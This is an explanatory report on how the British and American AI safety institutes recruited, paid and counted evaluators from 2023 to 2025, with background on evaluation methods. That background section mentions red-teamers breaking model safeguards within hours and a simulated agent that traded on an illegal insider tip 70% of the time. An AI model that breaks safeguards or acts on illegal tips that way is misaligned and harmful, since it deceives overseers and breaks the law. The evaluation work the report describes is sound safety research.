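# How government AI safety institutes recruited evaluators, and how training programmes responded, 2023–2025

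## What AI evaluators do and why governments wanted them in 2023

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence for serious risks. The British and American governments each announced one in the first week of November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Both wanted to examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so they had to hire evaluators, who design, build, run or interpret tests of such models. Few organisations did that work at the time, and most of the testing happened inside the companies that made the models. AI safety is the field that tries to understand and prevent harm from AI. A handful of small programmes outside universities already prepared newcomers for jobs in the field, and those newcomers might now also work for the two governments.

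### Forms of evaluation

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The UK institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined evaluations as systematic assessments of a system's "safety-relevant properties" and added that they are not pass-or-fail exams. Governments cared most about dangerous-capability evaluations, which look for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping with cyber attacks or acting without human control. The same methods work just as well on harmless subjects, which make them easier to understand.

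The cheapest method is the automated question set. Evaluators write questions, a program puts them to the model, and the evaluators score the replies, often with more software. The AI Safety Institute (2024) analysed how language models (the text-producing models behind chatbots) did on 101 microbiology questions, and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The same approach can measure tendencies as well as abilities. In another test, the institute's staff invented profiles of teenagers, varying their sex or their parents' occupations, and asked a model to recommend careers. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%.

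Question sets require a subject expert to write good questions, a programmer to run them in bulk, and enough statistics to separate a real difference from noise. They give a quick measure of what a model knows, but a model that scores 60% on microbiology may or may not be useful to someone in a laboratory. The institute treated these tests as broad but shallow, and used them to decide where to investigate further.

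Closer evaluation usually means red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model do what it should not. For example, a teacher might test a school chatbot that has been instructed never to write pupils' essays by rephrasing the request, pleading or pretending to be the head. Before the Bletchley summit, the institute worked with Faculty AI, a British AI company, to try a range of techniques against the safeguards of language models. Basic prompting broke the safeguards immediately, and more sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours. Red-teaming depends on knowledge of the threat, since a chemist or a security specialist knows which answers would matter, and on a feel for how models fail, which few chemists have.

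Human uplift studies measure what a person gains from using the model, which neither of the other methods does. *Our First Year*, an anniversary post by Ilott and Leung, the UK institute's director and chief technology officer, compared them to randomised controlled trials. An evaluator might ask a hundred people who have never programmed to fix a fault in a small program, giving them all a search engine and half of them a chatbot as well. The uplift is the gap between the two halves' success rates. The comparison group makes the study expensive and is easy to leave out. For the summit, experts at Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, broke a cyber attack into discrete tasks and scored language models on each against expert performance. The institute acknowledged that the findings rested on the experts' judgement, with no baseline of people working without a model, so they give little evidence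 of uplift. Running an uplift study takes people who can design experiments, recruit participants, and handle ethical review and data protection. Those skills are more common in psychology and medicine than in software.

The institute listed a fourth technique, the evaluation of AI agents, which are systems that can make longer-term plans, use tools such as web browsers and operate with some independence. To test an agent, the evaluator has to build a simulated environment for it to act in. Apollo Research, an outside partner, built one for the summit in which a model managed a share portfolio for a fictional company, knew that insider trading was illegal, and received an illegal tip while under pressure to perform. It traded on the tip 70% of the time. The institute warned against using one demonstration to draw conclusions about how often such things would happen outside a simulation. Most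 of the work in such a test is software engineering, including simulating the company, building the tools and recording every step the agent takes.

Employers divide most of this work between two technical jobs. Research engineers mostly build software and run experiments, while research scientists mostly set the questions and methods. The roles overlap, since someone who designs an agent test usually writes part of it. Specialists work alongside both. For example, the institute put Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, in charge of the researchers, engineers, and behavioural and social scientists working on societal impacts.

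### Who employed evaluators, and what worried governments

Much of the summit material came from outside government because the evaluators worked there. In November 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that only a small number of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and that most evaluations took place inside the leading AI companies. It did not give an exact number of organisations or say how many people did this work.

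The September progress report of the UK institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), names some of the outside organisations. ARC Evals, a non-profit later renamed METR, had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly whether a model could copy itself and keep itself going without human help. The Taskforce also announced partnerships with Trail of Bits and two more non-profits, the Center for AI Safety and the Collective Intelligence Project, and planned to work with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and RAND, the American policy research institute. Only some of these groups had evaluation as their main business. Trail of Bits sold security advice, and RAND studied many subjects besides AI.

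The government had almost no frontier AI researchers. The department employed roughly 1,500 civil servants, and only one was a frontier AI researcher when the Taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April. Hogarth called the researchers he wanted "some of the hardest people to hire in the world" and attributed this to the attention and money then going into AI. He had an interest in saying so because he was recruiting them, but the companies that made frontier models were indeed looking for people with the same skills.

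Hogarth said that without a neutral third party, companies testing their own models would be "marking their own homework". The department said that the companies' safety research had no common standard of quality or consistency, that outsiders could not verify the results of their evaluations, and that an external tester would be free of commercial pressure. It also argued that some tests, for example on weapons, require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. This argument applies to the non-profits as much as to the companies.

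These are good reasons for having evaluators outside the companies, but weaker reasons to think that government evaluators would solve the problem. The UK institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and it publishes only a selection of its results. Outside readers therefore have to take much of its work on trust too, although it has less to gain than the companies do. The institute is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

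Access to models is the other difficulty. In June 2023, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* reported that AI companies had committed to give the Taskforce early or priority access to models, but this created no legal duty. More than three years later, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) said that the institute still had no legal power to compel companies to share models and relied on their goodwill. It therefore needs staff whom the companies take seriously, which is another reason to compete for the same scarce people.

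### Seven names for two institutes

Both bodies have changed their names more than once, and the names turn up in job advertisements, course pages and graduates' biographies.

- **April 2023:** Foundation Model Taskforce (UK)
- **7 September 2023:** Frontier AI Taskforce (UK)
- **November 2023:** AI Safety Institute (UK)
- **1 November 2023:** US AI Safety Institute
- **14 February 2025:** AI Security Institute (UK)
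- **3 June 2025:** Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (US)
- **By 12 October 2026:** Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (US)

Testing was a small part of the British plan at first. In April 2023 the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* next-generation AI promised to spend the money on infrastructure and public service procurement, to give the country its own capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. The remit included safety and reliability alongside wide adoption and economic growth. In June ministers made safety research ahead of the summit a key focus, and in September the government renamed the Taskforce. UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a written ministerial statement, described the new name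 as an explicit acknowledgement of the Taskforce's role "in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". The same statement still gave the Taskforce's teams the jobs of strengthening British AI capability and finding public-sector uses for it.

In November 2023 those two jobs stayed in the department as policy work, while the new AI Safety Institute took the research team and three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information among governments, companies and academics. This change probably mattered most to people considering a career as an evaluator, because a temporary taskforce with a mixed brief had become a permanent employer with evaluation first among its functions.

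The change from "Safety" to "Security" narrowed the institute's remit. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, announced it at the Munich Security Conference and told the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, and it gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. In a written statement to the Commons (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), he maintained that the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier work. Its founding paper of 2023 listed biased outputs among its evaluation priorities, and a year before Kyle's announcement it chose to publish the careers-advice test, a test for bias, as a showpiece.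 The institute was still using the new name on 30 November 2026, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

*Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, dates the first announcement of the US institute to 1 November 2023. The U.S. Department of Commerce placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards (*At the Direction of President Biden*, 2023). The British had put evaluations first, but the US institute put standards first. It was to help develop standards for safety, security and testing, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could test for new risks.

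The Trump administration turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI on 3 June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave the centre six tasks, including voluntary standards, evaluations of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, assessments of foreign AI systems, and the defence of American firms against what the department called burdensome foreign regulation. Authenticating AI-generated content was no longer on the list. Investing News Network called the change a sharp departure, while FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the primary role as "more or less the same". Both can be right, because the stated purpose changed a great deal and the testing work changed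 much less. On paper, an evaluator who knew how to test a model for help with cyber attacks was as useful to CAISI as to its predecessor.

The American centre's latest renaming seems to have changed only vocabulary. In late September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", with a definition that covers exactly the same systems (Business Today, *'AI is like fake news'*). By 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was using the centre's new name. NIST's page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the six tasks of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" for "AI".

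### Training programmes and the problem of cause

Training programmes, meaning courses or mentorships outside universities that prepare people for AI safety jobs, existed before the Taskforce. Some were reading courses in which small groups discussed papers on the risks of AI. Engineering bootcamps such as ARENA taught people who could already program how to build language models and study how they work. In mentorship programmes, the best known of which is MATS, newcomers worked on research projects under established researchers. ARENA and MATS had both taken participants before the Taskforce began to assemble its research team in the summer of 2023, so each programme can be compared before and after that point.

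The order of events can only partly show whether training programmes changed what they taught in response to government hiring. A course that added evaluations before the government began hiring was not responding to it, but a later addition proves little. Frontier models were improving quickly throughout 2023, which gave companies, non-profits, charitable funders and governments the same reason to want evaluators at the same time. A course organiser who had never heard of the Taskforce might have added a week on evaluations anyway.

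Better evidence would tie a particular change to a particular employer. Examples include an organiser's explanation, given at the time, of why the syllabus changed, a course that taught with a government institute's software, or lessons designed by a government evaluator. Placements, the first relevant jobs that graduates take after a programme, also help but can mislead. If many graduates went to the UK institute, the programme may have adapted to the institute's needs, or the institute may have hired from the existing pool. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing what the programme taught before those graduates arrived, and how many of their classmates went to AI companies or to non-profits like METR with the same training.

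## The UK Frontier AI Taskforce: building a research team in 2023

The government appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the Taskforce on 18 June 2023. He had £100 million to spend and less than five months before the Bletchley summit. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the government had modelled the Taskforce on its Covid-19 vaccine unit. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had recruited Nitarshan Rajkumar, her department's one frontier AI researcher, who had three years of experience in the field. He and Hogarth began hiring together in July. Rajkumar stayed until August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

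### Who joined, and when

Hogarth announced his first recruits on 7 September, 11 weeks into the job. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, was joining as research director. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, would help plan the research programme until the summit. Hogarth did not name the other researchers but said they had worked at places including Microsoft, Google DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Oliver Ilott moved from the prime minister's private office to become the Taskforce's director.

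Hogarth announced two more senior recruits on 30 October, two days before the summit. Jade Leung had led OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of work. Rumman Chowdhury ran Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI systems for social harms, and had previously led Twitter's team on the ethics of machine learning. She was to work on societal impacts and what Hogarth called safety infrastructure.

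That week the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (Donelan, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). Some of the senior arrangements did not last. Hogarth wrote in the third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), that Krueger was returning to academia and that the institute would find "other ways of collaborating" with Chowdhury. Of the four people he had publicised in the autumn, Gal and Leung were still among the institute's leaders in February. By then he had also recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, who took charge of the societal work.

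### How the Taskforce found people

Hogarth began with an open call. He announced his appointment on Twitter with a form for AI specialists and safety researchers to express interest, according to The Independent's *Tech investor Ian Hogarth to chair Government's AI taskforce*. Someone with no connection to the Taskforce copied the call to the Effective Altruism Forum as *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its followers consider advanced AI one of the gravest risks to humanity, so the forum was a good place to find people who already wanted to do this work.

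The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz linked to the form on the discussion site LessWrong. The form invited people with diverse backgrounds to work "in or with" the Taskforce. It listed experience of running evaluations on language models and of three stages of making them: pretraining (initial training on a very large body of text), fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). One commenter assumed that the short timetable ruled out people who would still have to learn the job, and asked how much experience the Taskforce wanted.

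The adverts that followed in October were for experienced people. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* described two jobs advertised on LinkedIn. The senior research engineer needed excellent knowledge of "training, fine-tuning, scaffolding, prompting, deploying, and/or evaluating" advanced models. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a long task. The "and/or" meant that a candidate who had trained models but never evaluated one could qualify. The senior software engineer needed a record of building secure systems at scale, and would write tools for the researchers when existing software was not good enough. The vacancies Hogarth listed in February were also senior: head of engineering, senior research scientist, and team leaders for cyber and safeguards work.

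Personal networks also mattered, although nobody published a count of how many recruits came through them. Rajkumar was one of Krueger's PhD students. In June Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, encouraged the audience at an effective altruism conference in London to look for ways to join the government or work there on secondment while still employed elsewhere. In October Hogarth wrote in the Taskforce's second progress report that, on a trip to the San Francisco area, he had learned of researchers "telling their network to join" and of others using their goodwill with company leaders to promote the Taskforce's work. Researchers probably gave more weight to a respected colleague's endorsement than to a government advert.

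Some recruits did not have to leave their jobs. Gal kept his post at Oxford, and Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* described Krueger's role as consultative. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, came on secondment to develop evaluations of social effects. These arrangements gave Hogarth senior people within weeks, whereas full-time hires might have had to give up a professorship or a company. They also made it easy to leave, as Krueger did after six months.

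The Taskforce obtained other expertise without hiring anyone. By 30 October it had 11 partner organisations, which it had announced in three batches.

| Partner | Announced | Work for the Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals, later METR | 7 September | Risks from models slightly beyond the current frontier |
| Redwood Research | 7 September | Help with the same programme |
| RAND | 7 September | Help with the same programme |
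| Trail of Bits | 7 September | Cybersecurity risks |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 7 September | Evaluations of social effects |
| Center for AI Safety | 7 September | Links with the wider scientific community |
| Advai | 18 October | Vulnerabilities of frontier models |
| Faculty | 18 October | How much language models help a novice to do harm |
| Gryphon Scientific | 18 October | Language models as a tool for rapid progress in the life sciences |
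| Apollo Research | 30 October | Loss of human control over AI |
| OpenMined | 30 October | Technical infrastructure for safety research across organisations |

The government called most of these arrangements partnerships, but a press release reproduced in *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (Dean, 2023) used the word "contracts" for the three announced on 18 October. The progress reports do not include prices. By February 2024 Hogarth had more than 20 partners.

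The Taskforce wanted results to demonstrate at the summit, and outside firms could supply complete teams quickly. Gryphon Scientific already had specialists in biodefence and public health, whom a new government body would have struggled to recruit one at a time. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the Trail of Bits work, specialised in checking safety-critical software and had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes code, while she was at OpenAI. But when a contract ends, the contractor's staff take much of what they have learned with them.

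The contracts also make the Taskforce's effect on jobs harder to measure. If government money allowed Apollo Research to hire an evaluator, government demand partly created that job, but it would not appear in any count of government staff. The partners also competed with the Taskforce to hire people who wanted to test models. A training programme could therefore have responded to the Taskforce's spending even if none of its graduates went to work there.

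### Mission instead of pay

In the second progress report, Hogarth wrote that his hardest challenge was persuading leading AI researchers to join the government. Pay for machine learning researchers had "ballooned", and the leading companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn from the best people in the field. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote. The mission was to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models, and so help hold the companies to account.

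Hogarth did not try to match the companies' pay, and a rough calculation shows why. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) reported that the top machine learning researchers could earn several million dollars a year, and converted the Taskforce's £100 million into $126 million. At $3 million each, that would pay 42 such researchers for one year and leave nothing for computers, contracts or anyone else. Few of the people Hogarth wanted would have commanded that much, but the Taskforce's whole budget was small beside what the companies were spending.

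In September, Hogarth wrote that a core goal was to give government researchers the same resources for safety work that they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, including access to the companies' models and enough computing power to experiment on them. The second progress report promised use of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer planned for the University of Bristol. Neither the model access nor the computing power was certain when the first recruits joined, since Hogarth had declined to tell TIME what kind of access the government had secured and Bristol had not yet built the machine.

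Some people did accept lower pay for the work. Hogarth took no salary, and told TIME that recruits had been willing to take "a real pay cut". *Jade Leung* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that Leung took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI. She thought that a body representing the public, outside the AI companies, should decide how to govern AI systems. AI companies cannot easily offer recruits a role in such a body, whatever they pay.

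But Hogarth gave conflicting accounts of how well the argument worked. TIME reported in September that he believed neither budget nor competition from big technology companies had been a barrier to attracting talent. Less than eight weeks later, he called recruitment his hardest challenge. He might have been thinking of different people, since a committed safety researcher at a non-profit is easier to persuade than a highly paid engineer at OpenAI. He also had reason to sound confident while he was advertising jobs. Nobody published how many offers candidates turned down, so the evidence comes almost entirely from those who accepted. It shows that the mission could attract a small team in a few months, but not that it could make up for the pay gap in general.

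An employer's mission also affects who applies. People who already believe advanced AI is dangerous have more reason to accept a lower salary to test it than people who find that claim exaggerated. A low-paying employer with a strong mission will therefore tend to hire people who hold that belief, even if it advertises to everyone and never asks applicants for their opinions.

### Measuring the team in years of experience

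Hogarth reported the team's growth as its researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI. He introduced this measure tentatively in September, said in October that he would hold himself accountable to it, and by February called it "our core KPI" (key performance indicator).

The team's combined research experience was 3 years in June 2023, when Rajkumar was the only researcher. It rose to over 50 years by 7 September, 150 by 30 October and 168 by January 2024. Hogarth's claim in October to have "tripled the capacity" of the team in seven weeks matches the rise from 50 to 150 years, but does not mean that the number of researchers tripled.

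Headcounts are harder to find. In a parliamentary answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, the department said that it had 14 researchers in the Frontier AI Taskforce and intended to increase the number. The answer must date from between 7 September, when the Taskforce took that name, and early November, when the institute replaced it. The researchers' combined experience tripled from 50 to 150 years during those weeks, so the average for 14 people would be 3.6 years using the earlier total and 10.7 using the later one.

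Hogarth wrote in February 2024 that the institute had "onboarded 23 technical researchers" and aimed for a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The most natural reading is that 23 was the size of the whole team, but the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the same report, on its website, describes the 23 as new researchers since October. If so, the institute had 37 researchers, assuming it had kept all 14 of the earlier ones.

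| Date | Total years | Researchers | Average years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 7 September 2023 | Over 50 | 14, if the answer dates from then | About 3.6 |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 | 14, if the answer dates from then | 10.7 |
| January–February 2024 | 168 | 23, if that was the whole team | 7.3 |
| January–February 2024 | 168 | 37, if the 23 were new | 4.5 |

The 23 researchers were more likely the whole team than new recruits. Total experience rose by only 18 years between November and January, so 23 new researchers would have added less than a year each, after allowing for any experience that left with Krueger and Chowdhury. That is possible if nearly all of them were new to frontier AI, but it does not fit well with the senior posts Hogarth was advertising. In May 2024 the institute put its technical team at just over 30 researchers, so a team of 37 would have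 shrunk during a recruitment drive, while a team of 23 would have grown by about a third.

Under either reading, the measure favours senior hires. One researcher with ten years of experience adds as much as five with two years each, and someone who has just finished a training programme and never worked on frontier models adds nothing. Irving's eight years in machine learning would make up nearly 5% of the January total if all of them counted. A manager trying to meet this target with one vacancy would do best to hire the person with the longest record, even if two junior engineers would write more tests for the same money.

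The measure is also a limited guide to the team's expertise because Hogarth did not explain which jobs counted as frontier AI, or whether a professor who spent part of the week at the Taskforce counted in full. It does not separate experience of building models from experience of testing them, so it could include somebody who had spent six years making a language model faster without designing an evaluation.

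The 50-year total also doesn't show how many of the researchers were junior. If the 14 researchers were in post on 7 September and Gal accounted for 10 of the 50 years, the other 13 averaged about three years each. This is only an illustration, since nobody published individual figures, but the early team could have included several people near the start of their careers. The Taskforce's adverts and its choice to report total experience gave newcomers little sign of this. A training programme organiser who followed the Taskforce in 2023 would have learned that the government valued hands-on work with language models, but would have found little to suggest that it wanted beginners.

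### Criticism of the Taskforce's networks

In September 2023, soon after the first progress report, journalists began to ask whether the Taskforce's recruits, advisers and partners came from too narrow a circle. The criticism sharpened in October, when *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a report by the journalistic non-profit The Citizens, accused the Taskforce of being "riddled with conflicts of interest". A version appeared in Byline Times as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) on 30 October, the day of the second progress report. Both argued that people with links to big technology companies and to effective altruism had steered the government towards distant catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias.

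The articles focused on four people. Krueger had received about $2.3 million from funders connected with effective altruism, including $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest of these funders. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Clifford's investment company, Entrepreneur First, had two of DeepMind's founders as investors. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers in AI, had founded an institute in Montreal to which Google had given $10 million since 2016. The Citizens asked why the government had not chosen experts with a different outlook.

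Some of this is weak evidence about hiring, because Christiano, Clifford and Bengio sat on the Taskforce's advisory board and only Krueger was working on its research. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" the money, but at least $1 million of it was a grant for his research. Google's gifts to a large academic institute are also weak evidence about one professor's judgement. Christiano's case is more serious, because he had co-founded the Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of ARC Evals, which was one of the Taskforce's first partners. Neither article showed that he had influenced the Taskforce's choice of partner.

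Hogarth's own September report, which neither article used for this purpose, gives better evidence that the Taskforce recruited from a narrow circle. Three of the five former employers he listed, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, specialised in AI safety. Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety were also Taskforce partners. This overlap means that the Taskforce drew heavily on an existing community that already had views about which risks mattered. It need not reflect favouritism, because few organisations tested frontier models in 2023, and a chair who needed a team before November would have found many of the same people however he searched.

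The government rejected the criticism in general terms. In September a spokesperson disputed that effective altruism influenced its AI policy, and described Clifford as "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". A press release of late October, reproduced by UKPOL, said that the Taskforce had been recruiting "from all areas of the AI ecosystem, from security to computer science". The department did not respond when Byline Times asked how its rules on conflicts of interest worked in practice. However, according to the Taskforce's first progress report, the department's normal conflicts policy applied to all appointments. Hogarth also agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, according to the government's notice of his appointment.

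The advisory board was broader than its critics implied. The government told the House of Lords that its members came from national security, industry and the third sector, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. Three of the seven were security officials, including the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and a fourth was a general practitioner who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The board's membership is a better answer to the criticism of Hogarth's advisers than to the criticism of the researchers, most of whom he did not name in his reports. Chowdhury's appointment was his clearest move beyond the AI safety community, but she had given up the role by February.

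## The UK AI Safety Institute: growing to about a hundred technical staff

When Hogarth announced in February 2024 that Krueger and Chowdhury were leaving, he described their departures as part of focusing the team on "a core research and engineering roadmap". He may have decided that he now needed committed staff more than well-known names. He had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by December.

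### Counting the staff

The institute had just over 30 technical researchers by 20 May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). It had gained about two a month since February. It would have to gain almost three a month to reach even 50 by the end of December.

It is not clear whether the UK AI Safety Institute grew to about a hundred technical staff. Its first-anniversary review, in November 2024, reported that it had tested 16 models but did not give the number of people who tested them. TIME's January 2025 profile of the institute gave no headcount. Beaumont (2025), the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the team had grown during the year, but gave no number.

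If the institute grew steadily from 30 people in May 2024 to 100 in July 2026, it added about 2.7 a month and had roughly 50 at the end of 2024, near the bottom of the target range. Hiring is rarely that steady, though. The team may have passed 100 well before July 2026, which would raise the estimate, or done most of its growing in 2025, which would lower it. If the institute had already beaten its target by November 2024, it would also have had good reason to say so in the anniversary review. It may have met the target, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

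The figures for 2026 are clearer but don't quite agree. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute had "roughly 100 employees". In July the AI Security Institute claimed "over 100 technical staff" on its home page, and in November its *About* page gave "100+ technical staff" and listed the policy, operations and strategy teams separately. If the institute already had 100 technical staff in May, it had well over 100 employees in total.

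The newspaper probably used the technical figure as though it covered everybody. Growth between May and July can't explain much of the difference, since 2.7 people a month would add only five or six. The institute also takes people on secondment and on consulting contracts, and it may count some of these non-employees as technical staff. A recruitment site that carried AI Security Institute adverts in 2025 gave a plausible total of 126 employees but no source. The institute probably had about 100 technical staff by mid-2026 and an unknown number of others.

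"Technical staff" may also be a broader category than the "technical researchers" Hogarth counted in 2024. It could include software engineers who maintain the institute's systems but don't design tests. The number of evaluators has grown since early 2024, but perhaps by less than the rise from 23 to 100 suggests.

### How the institute pays people

The institute keeps its technical posts outside the British civil service's pay framework for digital, data and technology jobs (DDaT), on the grounds that they require deep expertise in frontier AI. It pays each technical employee a civil-service base salary plus a "technical talent allowance". According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, staff receive the allowance in the same pay cheque as their base salary and can spend it however they like.

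The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* advert of June 2026 lists the same five levels that the institute advertised in 2025. The last column below applies the 2026 employer pension rate, 28.97%, to the 2026 base salary.

| Level | Total salary, 2025 and 2026 | Base salary, 2025 | Base salary, June 2026 | Employer pension contribution, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | About £11,500 |
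| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | About £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | About £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | About £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | About £21,600 |

The institute pays pension contributions only on the base salary, so the pension is less generous than the rate suggests. At level 7 the contribution comes to about 15% of total pay, which is still a substantial benefit that someone comparing offers by salary alone would miss.

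Base salaries rose by between 8% and 12% from 2025 to 2026, but the institute cut the allowance by the same sum. Staff therefore received larger pension contributions but no more pay overall. The minimum pay for a level 4 post was £85,000 in both August 2024 and June 2026, although prices rose in between. Companies competing for the same people raised their offers over that period.

The institute could afford to pay more. Its *About* page gives its budget as £66 million per financial year. Paying 100 technical staff the level 7 salary and pension contribution would cost about £16.7 million, or a quarter of that. The rest has to cover computing, grants, other staff and outside contractors, but the £145,000 ceiling, which only senior leaders exceed, probably comes from limits on public-sector pay rather than a shortage of money.

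AI companies pay far more than the institute. Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025), a summary of a Financial Times report, gives pay ranges from the salary-tracking site Levels. Software engineers at OpenAI earned between about $238,000 and $1.34 million, and Meta's pay ran from $212,000 to $3.7 million. The New York Times converted the institute's maximum salary to about $195,000, so on these figures an experienced engineer on that salary earned less than a beginner at either company. The gap may be smaller for someone living in London, because the companies' ranges are in dollars and probably reflect American pay, including shares.

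The New York Times reported that many staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages to work at the institute, and that some described their time there as a "tour of duty". It gave the example of Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist who went to Harvard and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. He led the institute's red team. A company might have paid him several times as much, but he would probably have waited longer to lead a team there.

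Conflict-of-interest rules can add to the cost of joining. After he became chair, Hogarth sold holdings that included an early stake in Anthropic, a decision he called "expensive". Investors valued the company at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 the newspaper thought it could soon be worth $900 billion. Few newcomers own shares in an AI company, so this cost falls mainly on the experienced people whom the institute finds hardest to recruit.

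### A sister unit that missed its target

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) is a useful comparison because the government set it up in the same month as the institute. It sits in the same department and also needs people with AI skills, but it builds AI tools for the civil service. In February 2024, the month of Hogarth's target, the deputy prime minister Oliver Dowden promised it would have 70 staff.

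It had 46 at the beginning of June 2025, according to Fudzilla's account of the Financial Times report. It spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in the financial year to March 2025. In answer to a freedom of information request, the department attributed the underspend mainly to "delays in recruitment". It later denied that the unit had trouble hiring and said finding the best people could take time.

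Pay may explain some of the difference between the two bodies. The average salary at i.AI was £67,300, almost double the civil service median of £35,680 but close to the minimum salary for the institute's most junior technical staff. An engineer hired at level 4 by the institute would have earned at least £85,000.

But nearly 250 people had applied for i.AI's recently advertised posts, according to someone familiar with the matter. If that is right, the unit's difficulty was finding good enough applicants or getting them through the hiring process. The institute had a similar problem, since its own selection process had up to six stages.

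The missions also differed, and people who would take a pay cut to test advanced AI have less reason to take one to work on a tool that sorts responses to government consultations. The comparison cannot separate the effect of mission from that of pay. It also does not prove that the institute did better in 2024, because the institute's year-end headcount is missing. It does show that a government AI unit with money, a ministerial promise and hundreds of applicants could still be a third short of its target 16 months later.

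### The San Francisco office

In May 2024 the institute responded to competition from American companies by announcing an office near them, in San Francisco. It wanted to work more closely with the US government and recruit on both sides of the Atlantic. BusinessCloud reported that the office would open that summer and that Donelan expected it to draw on Silicon Valley's talent. Hogarth promised that the institute would soon advertise jobs there.

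There is little sign that the San Francisco office became an important source of staff. The institute's surviving job-board adverts from 2024 to 2026 are for posts in London. By November 2026 the *Careers* page listed London, Birmingham, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh, Salford and Bristol as locations, but no American city. The office may have closed, or remained a small base for existing staff. Pay would have been a bigger obstacle to recruiting there, because £145,000 buys less in San Francisco than in London and the better-paid jobs are nearby.

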